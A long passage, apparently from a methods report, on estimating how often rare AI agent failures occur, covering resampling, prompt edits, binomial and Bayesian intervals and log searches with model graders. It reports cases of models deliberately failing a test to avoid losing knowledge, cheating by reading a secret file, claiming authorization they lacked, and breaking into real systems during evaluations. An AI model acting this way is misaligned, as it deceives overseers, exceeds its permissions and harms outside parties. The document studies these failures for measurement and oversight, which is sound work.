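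Text in a prompt can also keep influencing a model after it is removed, through the reasoning it led to. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. They selected reasoning that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then gave progressively more of it to a copy of the model whose prompt did not include the hint. The copy gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the reasoning. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible.

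For the disk-cleaning agent, removing the old note just before the delete command could therefore have no effect even if the note had caused the deletion, because twenty steps of reasoning might already reflect it. The engineers would have to remove the note at the point where the agent first read it and let the model regenerate everything after that.

### Edits that change too much or too little

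Testing one change at a time can miss a cause when there are several. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a fundraising email for a company whose main client was using its drones to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model added warnings for the investors in 65% of runs. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden reduced the rate to 59%, a drop that could have been due to chance. Once the researchers had removed most of the other reasons for concern, the same change reduced the rate from 19% to 3%.

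Edits can also have unintended effects. In another of these experiments, DeepSeek R1 read in a document that it would lose knowledge instead of being deployed if it scored above 50% on an arithmetic test. It deliberately failed 60.5% of the time. This looks like self-preservation, but its reasoning was full of confusion about whether the user wanted it to fail. After Aditya and Gerson changed the instructions to clarify what the user wanted, the rate fell to 4.2%.

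*Model Incrimination*, a later version of this work, starts from the point that a concerning action does not establish misalignment, because it may come from confusion. Investigators need equal care before blaming confusion because the behavior disappeared when they clarified the situation. Enough rewriting can make almost any behavior disappear, and an edit meant to remove confusion may also change the incentive to misbehave. The evidence for a cause is more convincing if several different edits aimed at it stop the behavior and edits aimed at rival causes do not.

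### Asking the model

Investigators can also stop the transcript and ask the model what it is doing. This is quick, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when Anthropic told it that the answer was a private note. Opus 4.7 answered 75% of the time that it was authorized to attack the real company, but when the researchers then asked who had given permission, it always answered that it had none.

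A model's answers may also have little connection with what it does next. Anthropic asked the research model 300 times whether it would proceed if it knew that its target was real. In 225 answers it indicated that it would not, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. The question was hypothetical, so this is not strictly a contradiction, but a reassuring answer would have been a poor guide to the rest of the run.

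Kimi K2 Thinking cheated at the guessing game in most runs. When Aditya and Gerson asked about its own run, it described reading the secret file as legitimate about 80% of the time. It never did so when they asked about the same behavior in the third person. When asked to justify its changes to the fundraising email, Kimi K2.5 mentioned protecting investors in every case, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. Yet removing the ethical problem reduced the warnings about three times as much as any other single change.

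Anthropic nevertheless trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than resampling, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Its own investigation is a reason to be cautious about such evidence. In its July report, the company concluded, largely from what the models had written, that they believed they were in a simulation. It has since said that claim was too strong.

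A better way to test any explanation, whether from a person or a model, is to use it to predict the effect of an untried edit, then make the edit. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of test. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range of results for a short function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. If the names caused the error, neutral names should make it less frequent. With the names "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

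They also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity help predict the results of such edits. Three tools had worked in earlier studies on models trained to hide a particular behavior, but here they did not improve predictions over reading the transcript alone. Their output often included both the feature and the behavior but almost never indicated whether one caused the other.

Karvonen and colleagues ran 5 to 15 experiments per behavior for a total of about $1 to $2. They worked mostly with single responses to short prompts, and chose behaviors common enough to appear in a sample of 30. A comparable investigation of a rare agent failure would cost far more, because an agent's transcript can be thousands of times longer and measuring a behavior that occurs in 1% of continuations would take hundreds of samples per edit.

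## What one event, or none, says about the rate

Resampling measures how often a failure follows from one recorded moment. Estimating the rate per run requires counting runs and the failures among them. For an incident that cannot be reproduced, the count is one failure in everything the agent has done and none in the reruns. Counts this small still constrain the rate, but more loosely than most people expect.

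The standard tool is the binomial model. It assumes that every run fails with the same probability p, and that the runs are independent, so the outcome of one gives no information about another. The chance of exactly k failures in n runs is then

P(k) = [n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Agents break both assumptions, sometimes badly, but the effect on an estimate is easier to see after the simple case.

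### No failures in n runs

Suppose the engineers rerun the disk-cleaning task 20 times under the original conditions, and the agent never deletes the backups. With k = 0, the formula shrinks to (1 − p)^n. At a rate of 5%, the chance of 20 clean reruns is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the engineers can't rule out 5%. At a rate of 30% the chance is 0.08%, so they can rule that out. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

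(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the behavior doesn't recur in 20 reruns, the exact 95% upper bound on its rate is 13.9%. An agent that deleted the backups in one run out of eight would still complete all 20 reruns without deleting them about 7% of the time.

The approximation 3/n is called the "rule of three". Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for samples above 30, so that they would not take a complication rate of zero as proof of safety. The same calculation appears in work on language models. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that turns written descriptions into a formal engineering language.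 The system had no failures in 604 cases, which gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on its failure rate. That bound applies only to the mixture of prompts and models in the test.

Upper bounds are poor substitutes for estimates, especially when you combine several. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds. Suppose a run uses ten tools, and engineers have tested each one 300 times without a failure. The 95% upper bound on each tool's failure rate is about 1%, and adding the ten bounds gives 10% for the whole run. But the chance of seeing no failures in all 3,000 tests depends on the sum of the ten rates, and the 95% upper bound on that sum is only about 1%.

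### One failure in 10,000 runs

Now suppose the company has records of 10,000 runs, with one deletion. The obvious estimate is one in 10,000. For the range around it, the classical answer is the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Its lower end is the rate at which one or more failures would have had only a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the rate at which one failure or none would have had only a 2.5% chance:

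lower end: 1 − (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.025, so p = 0.0000025

upper end: (1 − p)^10,000 + 10,000 × p × (1 − p)^9,999 = 0.025, so p = 0.00056

The interval runs from 0.25 to 56 deletions per 100,000 runs, a factor of about 220. At 1,000 runs a night, the company could see anything from one deletion every 13 months to one every two days. Ten deletions in 100,000 runs would give the same estimated rate, but the interval would be 4.8 to 18.4 per 100,000, a factor of less than four.

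This interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When no events have been seen, the lower limit is zero, so the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end. Splitting the 5% would give an upper limit of about 3.7/n instead of 3/n, so a reader comparing two reports should check which version each one used.

The error bars in most evaluations of language models come from a different formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT):

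estimate ± 1.96 × √(estimate × (1 − estimate) ÷ n)

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that intervals based on the central limit theorem work poorly for small tests. With no failures, the interval has zero width, as though the rate were certainly zero. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide and recommend either the approximate Wilson interval or a Bayesian one.

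| Method | 0 failures in 20 runs | 1 failure in 10,000 runs (rate per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0% to 0% | −0.96 to 2.96 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 0.025 to 5.6 |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0.18 to 5.7 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 0.24 to 5.6 |

The exact, Wilson and Bayesian intervals agree closely at the upper end, which matters most for safety. They differ by a factor of ten at the lower end, where the exact interval is the better choice for rare failures. If the true rate were one in 100,000, about 10% of 10,000-run sets would contain a failure, and in those sets the Wilson and Bayesian intervals would lie entirely above the true rate. The simulations that favored those two methods drew true rates evenly between 0% and 100%, so very few resembled this case.

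### How many reruns it takes to see a repeat

The same formula gives the number of reruns needed for a 95% chance of at least one repeat:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| True rate per run | Chance that 20 reruns are all clean | Reruns for a 50% chance of a repeat | Reruns for a 95% chance of a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 7 | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 14 | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 69 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 693 | 2,995 |
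| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

The engineers can't tell which row of the table applies to them, because they don't know the rate. They need about 30,000 reruns if the rate is one in 10,000, but about 1.2 million if it is at the lower end of the exact interval. The table's figures also hold only if every rerun restores the conditions of the original run, including any rare situation that triggered the failure.

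### Stopping at the first failure

So far, the company has chosen the number of runs, 10,000, in advance. More often, people start counting because something went wrong. For example, the agent deletes the backups, the company switches it off, and someone estimates the rate by dividing one by the number of runs up to that point.

This overstates the rate on average, because n now depends on when the failure happened. The chance that the first failure comes on run n is p × (1 − p)^(n − 1). Multiplying by 1/n and adding up over every possible n gives

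average of 1/n = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × ln(1/p)

For a true rate of one in 10,000, the average estimate is 9.2 in 10,000, about nine times too high. A few very early failures cause most of the excess, since a company whose agent fails on its tenth run will estimate 10%. The typical error is much smaller. Half of companies would see a failure within 6,932 runs and estimate at least 1.4 in 10,000, while 37% would go more than 10,000 runs without one and estimate too low a rate.

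Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, found the correction for a count that stops at the k-th event. *Inverse Statistical Variates* (1945) describes the setting his method came from, in which someone counts blood cells under a microscope until they have recorded a fixed number. The unbiased estimate, meaning the one that is right on average, is

(k − 1) ÷ (n − 1)

The stopping rule guarantees that the last run is a failure, so the correction removes that run from both counts. For k = 2, the chance that the second failure comes on run n is (n − 1) × p² × (1 − p)^(n − 2). Multiplying this by the estimate, 1/(n − 1), cancels the first factor. Adding up over n then gives the estimate's average value, p² × [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …], which equals p² ÷ p, or p.

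For k = 1, the formula gives an estimate of zero, even though the company has just lost its backups. The exception is when the very first run fails. The formula then gives 0/0, and the estimate has to be 100% for the average to come out right. The unbiased estimate is therefore 100% with probability p and zero the rest of the time. This averages exactly p, but neither value is a sensible estimate of the rate.

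The paradox is a problem with unbiasedness as a goal. An unbiased method's errors cancel out over many hypothetical investigations, which is little help to someone who has only one. The failure shows that the rate is above zero, and the clean runs before it show that it is not high. An interval can express both facts. Under this stopping rule, the upper end is the rate at which a wait of at least 10,000 runs would have had a 2.5% chance, so the exact interval becomes 2.5 in a million to 3.7 in 10,000. The rule lowers the upper end by a third, which is a small change compared with the width of the interval.

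If the company can safely keep going, for example on a copy of its disks, it can stop at a later failure instead. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) explains that no fixed number of trials can guarantee a given accuracy for every possible rate, so the number has to depend on the results. Haldane's formula for the variance implies a typical relative error of about 1/√k after k failures, or roughly 32% after ten. At a rate of one failure in 10,000 runs, ten failures would take 100,000 runs on average.

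### A Bayesian estimate

A Bayesian estimate uses the data to update a prior, which describes how plausible each rate was beforehand. The simplest prior is uniform, with every rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible. As Bowyer and colleagues note, the updated distribution is then Beta(1 + failures, 1 + clean runs). One failure in 10,000 runs gives Beta(2, 10,000), whose average is 2 ÷ 10,002, or 2.0 in 10,000. The update is the same whether the company set the number of runs in advance or stopped at the first failure.

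The uniform prior is not neutral, however, because it implies a 50% chance that the agent fails more often than not and only a one in 10,000 chance that its failure rate is below one in 10,000. Those odds are implausible for an agent that a company has chosen to run every night. Two common alternatives are the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight near 0% and 100%, and a prior that gives equal weight to each tenfold range of failure rates from one in a billion to 100%.

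| Prior | Average rate per 10,000 | 95% interval per 10,000 | Chance of another failure in the next 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.0 | 0.24 to 5.6 | 75% |
| Jeffreys | 1.5 | 0.11 to 4.7 | 65% |
| Equal weight to each tenfold range | 1.0 | 0.025 to 3.7 | 50% |

After one failure, the averages differ only by a factor of two, so either prior is acceptable as long as the report states which one it used. After no failures, the choice of prior can largely determine the estimate. With 10,000 clean runs, the uniform prior gives an average of 1.0 in 10,000 and the tenfold prior gives 0.09 in 10,000. Starting the tenfold prior at one in a million instead of one in a billion raises its average to about 0.25 in 10,000.

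*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such disagreements are a reason to replace supposedly neutral priors with priors based on what people know. For an agent, that could be the failure rates of earlier versions on the same work. The paper also argues that deliberately cautious numbers can backfire when they are used in later decisions. The objection to informed priors is that they let a developer who is confident in its product report a low rate on very little evidence. Publishing the counts alongside the prior resolves much of this problem, because a skeptical reader can then redo the calculation with a different prior.

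### Even and uneven rates

The binomial model gives every run the same probability of failure, but the same average can hide very different patterns. Consider two possibilities for the disk-cleaning agent:

- Even: in every situation, the agent deletes the backups in one run out of 10,000.
- Uneven: in 1% of situations, such as a particular arrangement of folders, it deletes them in 1% of runs. In all others it never does.

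Both average one in 10,000. Runs in freshly chosen situations can't distinguish them, since each such run has the same overall chance of failure under either pattern. Reruns in the original situation can. If the pattern is uneven, the incident must have happened in one of the bad situations, because the others never fail, so every rerun there has a 1% chance of failing. The chance of 300 clean reruns is

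even: 0.9999^300 = 97%

uneven: 0.99^300 = 4.9%

The clean reruns favor the even pattern by about 20 to 1. An engineer who had considered the two patterns equally likely should now consider the even one about 95% likely. A single repeat among the 300 would instead favor the uneven pattern by about 5 to 1, and two repeats by about 500 to 1.

These odds are specific to this uneven pattern. If the agent instead failed at a rate of one in 1,000 in 10% of situations, the average would still be one in 10,000, but the chance of 300 clean reruns would be 74%. The reruns would then hardly distinguish that pattern from the even one. They mainly rule out a rate well above 1% in the original situation.

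The pattern matters to customers even though the average is the same. If the risk is uneven, a customer whose folders have the dangerous arrangement every night has a 97% chance of losing backups within a year. If the risk is even, every customer has about a 3.6% chance.

A language model's rate of misbehavior often varies from one request to another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once at temperature zero. When it answered each one 10,000 times at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change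 the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude.

The reruns have to use the exact original situation. If a tidied-up version of the prompt has a rate a hundred times lower, 300 reruns without misbehavior would favor the even pattern only because the prompt had changed. These results are for single replies to harmful requests, and an agent's situation has many more details that could matter.

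### Runs that are not independent

Repeated runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together, which makes them less informative than the same number of runs on different tasks. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured this with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks instead of luck within a task. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts. Their formula for the variance of an average implies that, with T runs of each task,

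equivalent number of independent runs = (total runs) ÷ (1 + (T − 1) × ICC)

With 64 runs of each of 50 questions and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the 3,200 runs give about as much information as 98 independent runs. For estimating an average, adding different questions therefore usually helps more than repeating the same ones. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, four runs of each of 100 tasks gave a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs of each of ten tasks. An investigator therefore needs to rerun the original situation to find out whether it is unusually dangerous, and to run many different situations to estimate the overall rate.

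When failures are rare, a small ICC does not mean that all situations have similar failure rates. In the uneven pattern above, the agent fails 1% of the time in some situations and never in others, yet the ICC is only about 0.01 because chance accounts for nearly all the variation in such a rare outcome.

The Anthropic incidents show how much dependence between events can affect a count. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six in which the model broke into real systems. The seventh turned up later, in transcripts the review had missed. Four of the six were the Opus 4.7 runs against the same company, and a misunderstanding with the outside partner had left the internet connection open in all six.

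| What counts as one event | Events | Rate per 100,000 runs | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run | 6 | 4.3 | 1.6 to 9.3 |
| An incident | 3 | 2.1 | 0.4 to 6.2 |
| The misconfiguration | 1 | 0.7 | 0.02 to 4.0 |

Counting the six runs as independent gives the smallest ratio between the interval's upper and lower ends, about six to one, but is the least defensible of the three choices. Even counting three incidents ignores their common cause. A fuller calculation would group the runs without incidents in the same way, but that requires knowing how many different exercises the 141,006 runs included. The four Opus 4.7 runs may also have influenced one another directly, if the suspicious accounts in the company's system came from other runs of the exercise.

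The same problem affects experiments on a single transcript. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 about possible harm after different actions, and noted that collecting more answers after the same actions would barely improve precision because those answers are highly correlated.

Investigators can handle dependence by making the task the unit of analysis. *FIRE* (2026), a study of ways to make agents more reliable, averages the two attempts at each task and calculates its intervals by resampling whole tasks. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) describes 30 runs of a model as six groups of five rather than as 30 independent trials. Bowyer and colleagues found that when questions came in related groups, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group produced reliable intervals at every sample size they tried.

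The 604 clean translations were combinations of prompts and models. If every prompt went to all four models, there were only 151 different prompts. Counting each prompt once, to be cautious, would raise the upper bound on the rate from 0.5% to about 2%.

Multiplying small probabilities can also give the wrong answer when the events are dependent. Suppose the agent loses the backups only if it misreads a note and skips a final check, and each mistake happens in 1% of tests. If the mistakes are independent, both happen in one run out of 10,000. If the same truncated folder listing causes both, they happen together in one run out of 100. Testing the two steps separately would not distinguish these cases, because each mistake would appear in 1% of tests either way.

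### What counts as one trial

An upper bound applies to a specific unit, such as a run or an action, and converting it to another unit takes assumptions. Suppose the company has 1,000 clean runs of 200 actions each. The upper bound is 0.3% per run, or 1.5 in 100,000 per action. Customers then start using the agent for runs of 2,000 actions. If every action carries the same risk, the bound for these longer runs is about 3%. If the risk comes from how a run starts, the bound is still 0.3%. The company can't tell from its test which is true, because all the test runs were the same length.

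Investigators also need to define what counts as one failure. Mythos 5 took many harmful actions in the run that uploaded the malicious package, and counting each one separately would make one bad run look like dozens of failures.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the answer can depend on what carries over from one attempt to the next. It reanalyzes a published test of two Gemini 1.0 models on a four-step task. Researchers had started each model ten times at the beginning of each step, and it failed every time, which gives 40 clean results per model. Failure is the safe outcome here because the test measured a dangerous ability. The paper calculates how many single-step attempts a model could make with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task would stay at or below 1%.

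With four equally hard steps, the record allows a success rate of up to about 8.8% per step. If a failed attempt sends the model back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, which has a chance of about six in 100,000 from any given start. It would take 169 attempts to bring the chance of completing all four steps close to 1%. If the model keeps its progress, it needs any four successes, and 10 attempts are enough to bring the chance close to 1%.

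Both numbers depend on the assumptions that no hidden condition makes all the attempts succeed together, and that a model that reaches a step by itself does no better there than one placed at its start. The 40 results can't confirm either assumption. For an agent that saves files and notes between sessions, 10 is probably the more relevant answer, because the agent keeps much of its progress after a failure.

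The choice of exposure can change a rate even more than the choice of unit. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and logs from helper agents. Seven runs in that total is a rate of 1.5 per 100 million, about 3,000 times lower than the six in 141,006 from the July review. Both rates are correct, but most of the added transcripts were not cybersecurity exercises with a possible route to the internet. An exposure that would explain the behavior is narrower than either total and includes only runs in which the network was open and the model could not get the flag within the exercise. If there were only a few dozen such runs, the rate among them would be very high.

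### Behaviors that nobody was looking for

An incident often attracts attention because it is strange, but many other strange behaviors would have attracted attention too. Suppose an agent could do 1,000 different things that would each prompt an investigation, and each has a rate of one in ten million per run. In 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing at least one of them is about 63%. If investigators see one such event, they will estimate the rate of that behavior as one in 10,000, which is 1,000 times the true rate. Even the lower end of the exact interval, 2.5 in a million, will be 25 times the true rate.

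The estimate of one in 10,000 is accurate for a broader category, which is any of the 1,000 behaviors. For an agent that deletes backups, the broader category might be any irreversible loss of customers' data. The broader category is usually more useful too, because customers care about the loss and not about which command caused it.

The same selection happens between companies. If 100 companies each run an agent 10,000 times and the true rate is one in a million, on average one of them will see a failure. That company will publish an estimate of one in 10,000, which is 100 times too high, and the other 99 will have nothing to publish.

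Anthropic's July review is less exposed to this problem because the reviewers knew what they were looking for before they opened the transcripts. The review began after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, so the reviewers looked for models that had reached the internet. They still had to decide afterwards which cases were serious, and a log search can miss cases or raise false alarms.

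Reexamining only the worst results causes a similar bias. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* reports reexamining combinations of model and task that had scored low. It warns that their average score would be expected to rise even without real improvement, because some of the low scores were bad luck. For the same reason, a team that investigates its worst-looking task can expect fewer failures the next time.

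The cleanest remedy is to use the incident only to define the behavior, then count that behavior in runs that weren't used to define it. If the company finds no deletions in the next 10,000 runs of an unchanged agent, the upper bound of three in 10,000 doesn't depend on how anyone noticed the original deletion. However, this estimate leaves out the company's only event. A Bayesian estimate can recover some of that information, but its prior has to reflect how many other behaviors would also have caught the company's attention.

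## Searching the logs for further cases

A company that has kept its agent's transcripts can search them for other cases of the same behavior. The aim is to turn one event into a count over a known number of runs, such as four deletions in a million. Searching costs far less than running the agent another million times, and the old runs took place under real conditions. It works only if the company recorded enough to recognize the behavior.

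Sometimes nobody else will report the other cases. According to Anthropic's July report, when the company contacted the organizations its models had broken into, neither of the two it could reach had noticed anything.

### The steps of a search

Suppose the company behind the disk-cleaning agent has a million old transcripts and knows of one run that deleted customer backups.

1. **Define the behavior.** The engineers write the definition before they search, and make it broad enough to cover similar harm, such as any permanent loss of customer data that the instructions did not call for. It has to settle borderline cases, such as a delete command that the server refused.
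2. **Fix the set of transcripts.** They list every run from a separate source, such as the program that starts the agent each night, and check which runs have no transcript.
3. **Screen cheaply.** A simple program looks for something the behavior can't happen without. Here that is any command that removes, overwrites or moves files.
4. **Review what the screen flags.** A model grader usually reads these transcripts first, and people read the ones it picks out.
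5. **Check a random sample of the rest.** Otherwise the engineers can't tell whether the screen works.

A scale is more useful than a yes-or-no label for borderline cases. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) used four levels to label flaws in agent tests: no evidence, possible, clear but apparently harmless, and clear with an effect on the result. A company that records the level can count only the serious cases and later change which levels it counts.

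The search should find the original incident. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the screen or the set of logs. But because that incident prompted the search, it doesn't belong in the count.

### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic began its review on July 23, 2026, and found three incidents by the end of the next day. To get through about 141,000 transcripts that quickly, it used what it calls an agentic search, in which an AI agent helps decide where to look. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier.

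The mistake was in step 2. The fourth incident wasn't among the 141,000 transcripts, so even the most careful reading would not have found it.

In its wider search, Anthropic first screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. This flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

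Finding all four again is a useful check, but four is a small number. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four also all happened in hacking exercises from the same partner, so a search that finds them may be much worse at finding an agent that does damage in some other way.

A random sample of the unflagged transcripts could not have ruled out missed cases either. If someone had read 1,000 of the roughly 472 million and found none, the 95% upper bound on the rate would have been 0.3%, which still allows for 1.4 million missed cases. To lower the bound to ten cases, they would have had to read about 140 million transcripts. A small random sample can still show that the screen is badly broken, for example because it can't parse one server's log format.

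*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on labels assigned by language models, describes the same asymmetry. False alarms are easy to measure because few items are flagged and one can read a sample of them. Misses are harder to measure because they are a tiny share of a very large group. The paper recommends sampling both groups and reading most heavily where misses are likely. For the disk-cleaning agent, that could mean runs that ended abnormally or used the same server as the known deletion. If there are 10,000 such runs and the engineers read 1,000 of them at random without finding a case, the upper bound for that group is about 30 cases, but the bound for all the other runs does not change.

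The engineers could also plant cases to find out how much a search misses. For example, they could insert a deletion of backups into copies of 100 ordinary transcripts and count how many the search returns. Mohl and colleagues made artificial cases while developing their graders because the real transcripts contained so few clear ones, but they left the artificial cases out of the final evaluation. Planted cases resemble the failures their makers expect, so they probably make a search appear better than it is.

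### Three in 141,006

The first search gives a naive rate of 3 incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 21 per million, with an exact 95% interval of 4 to 62 per million. For three reasons, this rate is not the probability that an AI agent breaks into a real system.

The rate is an average over runs with different exposure. It must have been much higher than average among the runs with an open connection and no reachable solution. It is probably much lower than average for a customer's coding agent, which nobody has told to break into anything and which runs with the safeguards that these tests switched off.

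The runs are also related. The three incidents had a common cause, so the interval, which assumes independent runs, is too narrow.

Detection was also incomplete. Counting the incident in the overlooked transcripts requires adding those transcripts to the denominator too, so the corrected rate is not 4 in 141,006. If the search caught only half of the incidents in the original set, the true count would be about six and the rate 43 per million. The interval of 4 to 62 per million shows only how much a count of three could vary by chance if the search had found every incident.

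### A thousand false alarms

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags by mistake. (Papers often give the specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.)

Suppose that 10 of the company's million transcripts contain a true case, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. That would be a very good grader. It flags

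true cases: 10 × 0.8 = 8

false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The grader has reduced a million transcripts to about a thousand and kept eight of the ten real cases, so fewer than 1% of the flagged transcripts contain the misbehavior. An engineer who reads the first 50 will most likely find nothing, and may wrongly conclude that the grader is useless or that the behavior never happened again.

A second grader can shorten the list. If it accepts 95% of the true cases and 2% of the false alarms, people will have about 28 transcripts left to read, of which seven or eight are true cases. This assumes that the two graders make different mistakes, but versions of the same model will often make the same ones.

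Cases that develop over many steps are especially easy to miss. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders and the model that grades its conversations. The grader was reasonably good at catching errors within a single reply, such as an invented statistic or the wrong language, but much worse at catching errors that depend on earlier turns, such as an order placed without proper confirmation. Deleting backups is an error of the second kind if the instruction to keep them came 300 steps earlier. A model's stated reasoning can also mislead a reviewer, human or model.

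### Correcting the count

Epidemiologists have long had to estimate how common a disease is from a test that makes mistakes. The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, starts from the share of items that the test flags:

flagged rate = (true rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

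*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for model graders, estimating both error rates from examples whose true labels are known. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way.

The correction works well when the behavior is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in "skills", which are add-ons that give agents new abilities. The classifier flagged 26.1% of them. On 200 hand-checked skills, its sensitivity was 82.5% and its false-alarm rate 5.8%, so the corrected rate is

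(26.1% − 5.8%) ÷ (82.5% − 5.8%) ≈ 26.5%

The misses and false alarms nearly cancel. If the false-alarm rate were really 4.8%, the answer would change by only about one percentage point.

In the company's search, the flagged rate is 1,008 in a million. If the false-alarm rate is exactly 0.1%, the formula correctly gives ten cases. But the engineers have only an estimate of the false-alarm rate, and the result depends almost entirely on it.

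| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected number of true cases |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 635 |
| 0.09% | 135 |
| 0.10% | 10 |
| 0.11% | −115 |
| 0.20% | −1,243 |

The formula subtracts one large number from another to find a small one, so a relatively small error in either can be larger than the result. If the engineers tested the grader on 10,000 harmless transcripts and saw ten false alarms, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate would be about 0.05% to 0.18%, which covers most of the table. To estimate the number of cases to within five, they would need about 240 million harmless transcripts. Even knowing the rate exactly would not be enough, because the number of false alarms in a million transcripts varies by about 60 either way by chance.

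A grader that is better by the usual measure would not solve this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a grader's quality by Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. When J is small, the correction divides by a small number and becomes unstable, and the corrected figure can be further from the truth than the raw one. The exam-answer graders in the paper's case study had a J between 0.09 and 0.67. The company's grader has a J of about 0.8, but its correction still fails because the behavior is so rare.

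Newer methods such as prediction-powered inference, which Fiedler found more stable, have the same problem. The simplest form of this method takes a random sample, labels it by hand, and subtracts the grader's average error in the sample from the flagged rate. A random sample of 1,000 of the company's transcripts would almost certainly contain no true case, and would contain about one false alarm on average. The estimate would be 8 cases in the million if the sample contained exactly one false alarm, 1,008 if it contained none, and −992 if it contained two.

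The practical remedy is to read everything the grader flags. That removes the false alarms by hand, and the correction becomes a simple division:

estimated true cases = confirmed cases ÷ sensitivity = 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10

The grader's sensitivity remains uncertain. If the engineers had only ten known cases to test it on and it caught eight, the exact interval for its sensitivity would run from 44% to 97%, and the estimate would range from about 8 to 18 true cases. That range doesn't allow for chance in the number of cases found in the logs, which was also eight. Even a perfect score on a few known cases would leave the sensitivity uncertain. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) includes a calculation that treats the flagged rate and both error rates as uncertain, even when a grader made no mistakes in the test.

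If the search confirms no cases at all, imperfect sensitivity loosens the rule of three:

95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (number of transcripts × sensitivity)

Mohl and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to decide how many transcripts to check. They assumed that the transcripts were independent, that people notice 80% of flaws and that graders notice 50%. To rule out a flaw that affected 5% or more of a test's transcripts, they needed to find no flaws in about 75 transcripts if people read them, or about 120 if a grader read them.

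If a search detects none of the true cases, its count cannot be corrected for the cases it missed. In one batch of 100 conversations with the ordering agent, the automatic check meant to block faulty versions flagged none, while human readers confirmed 23 separate defects. Based on the check's results, the rule of three would have put the failure rate below 3%. The check had not been connected to the grader's quality scores and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the grader had noted a suspected bug in 125, and the check had passed them all. Before trusting a log search that finds nothing, it is worth checking that a flag would have reached somebody.

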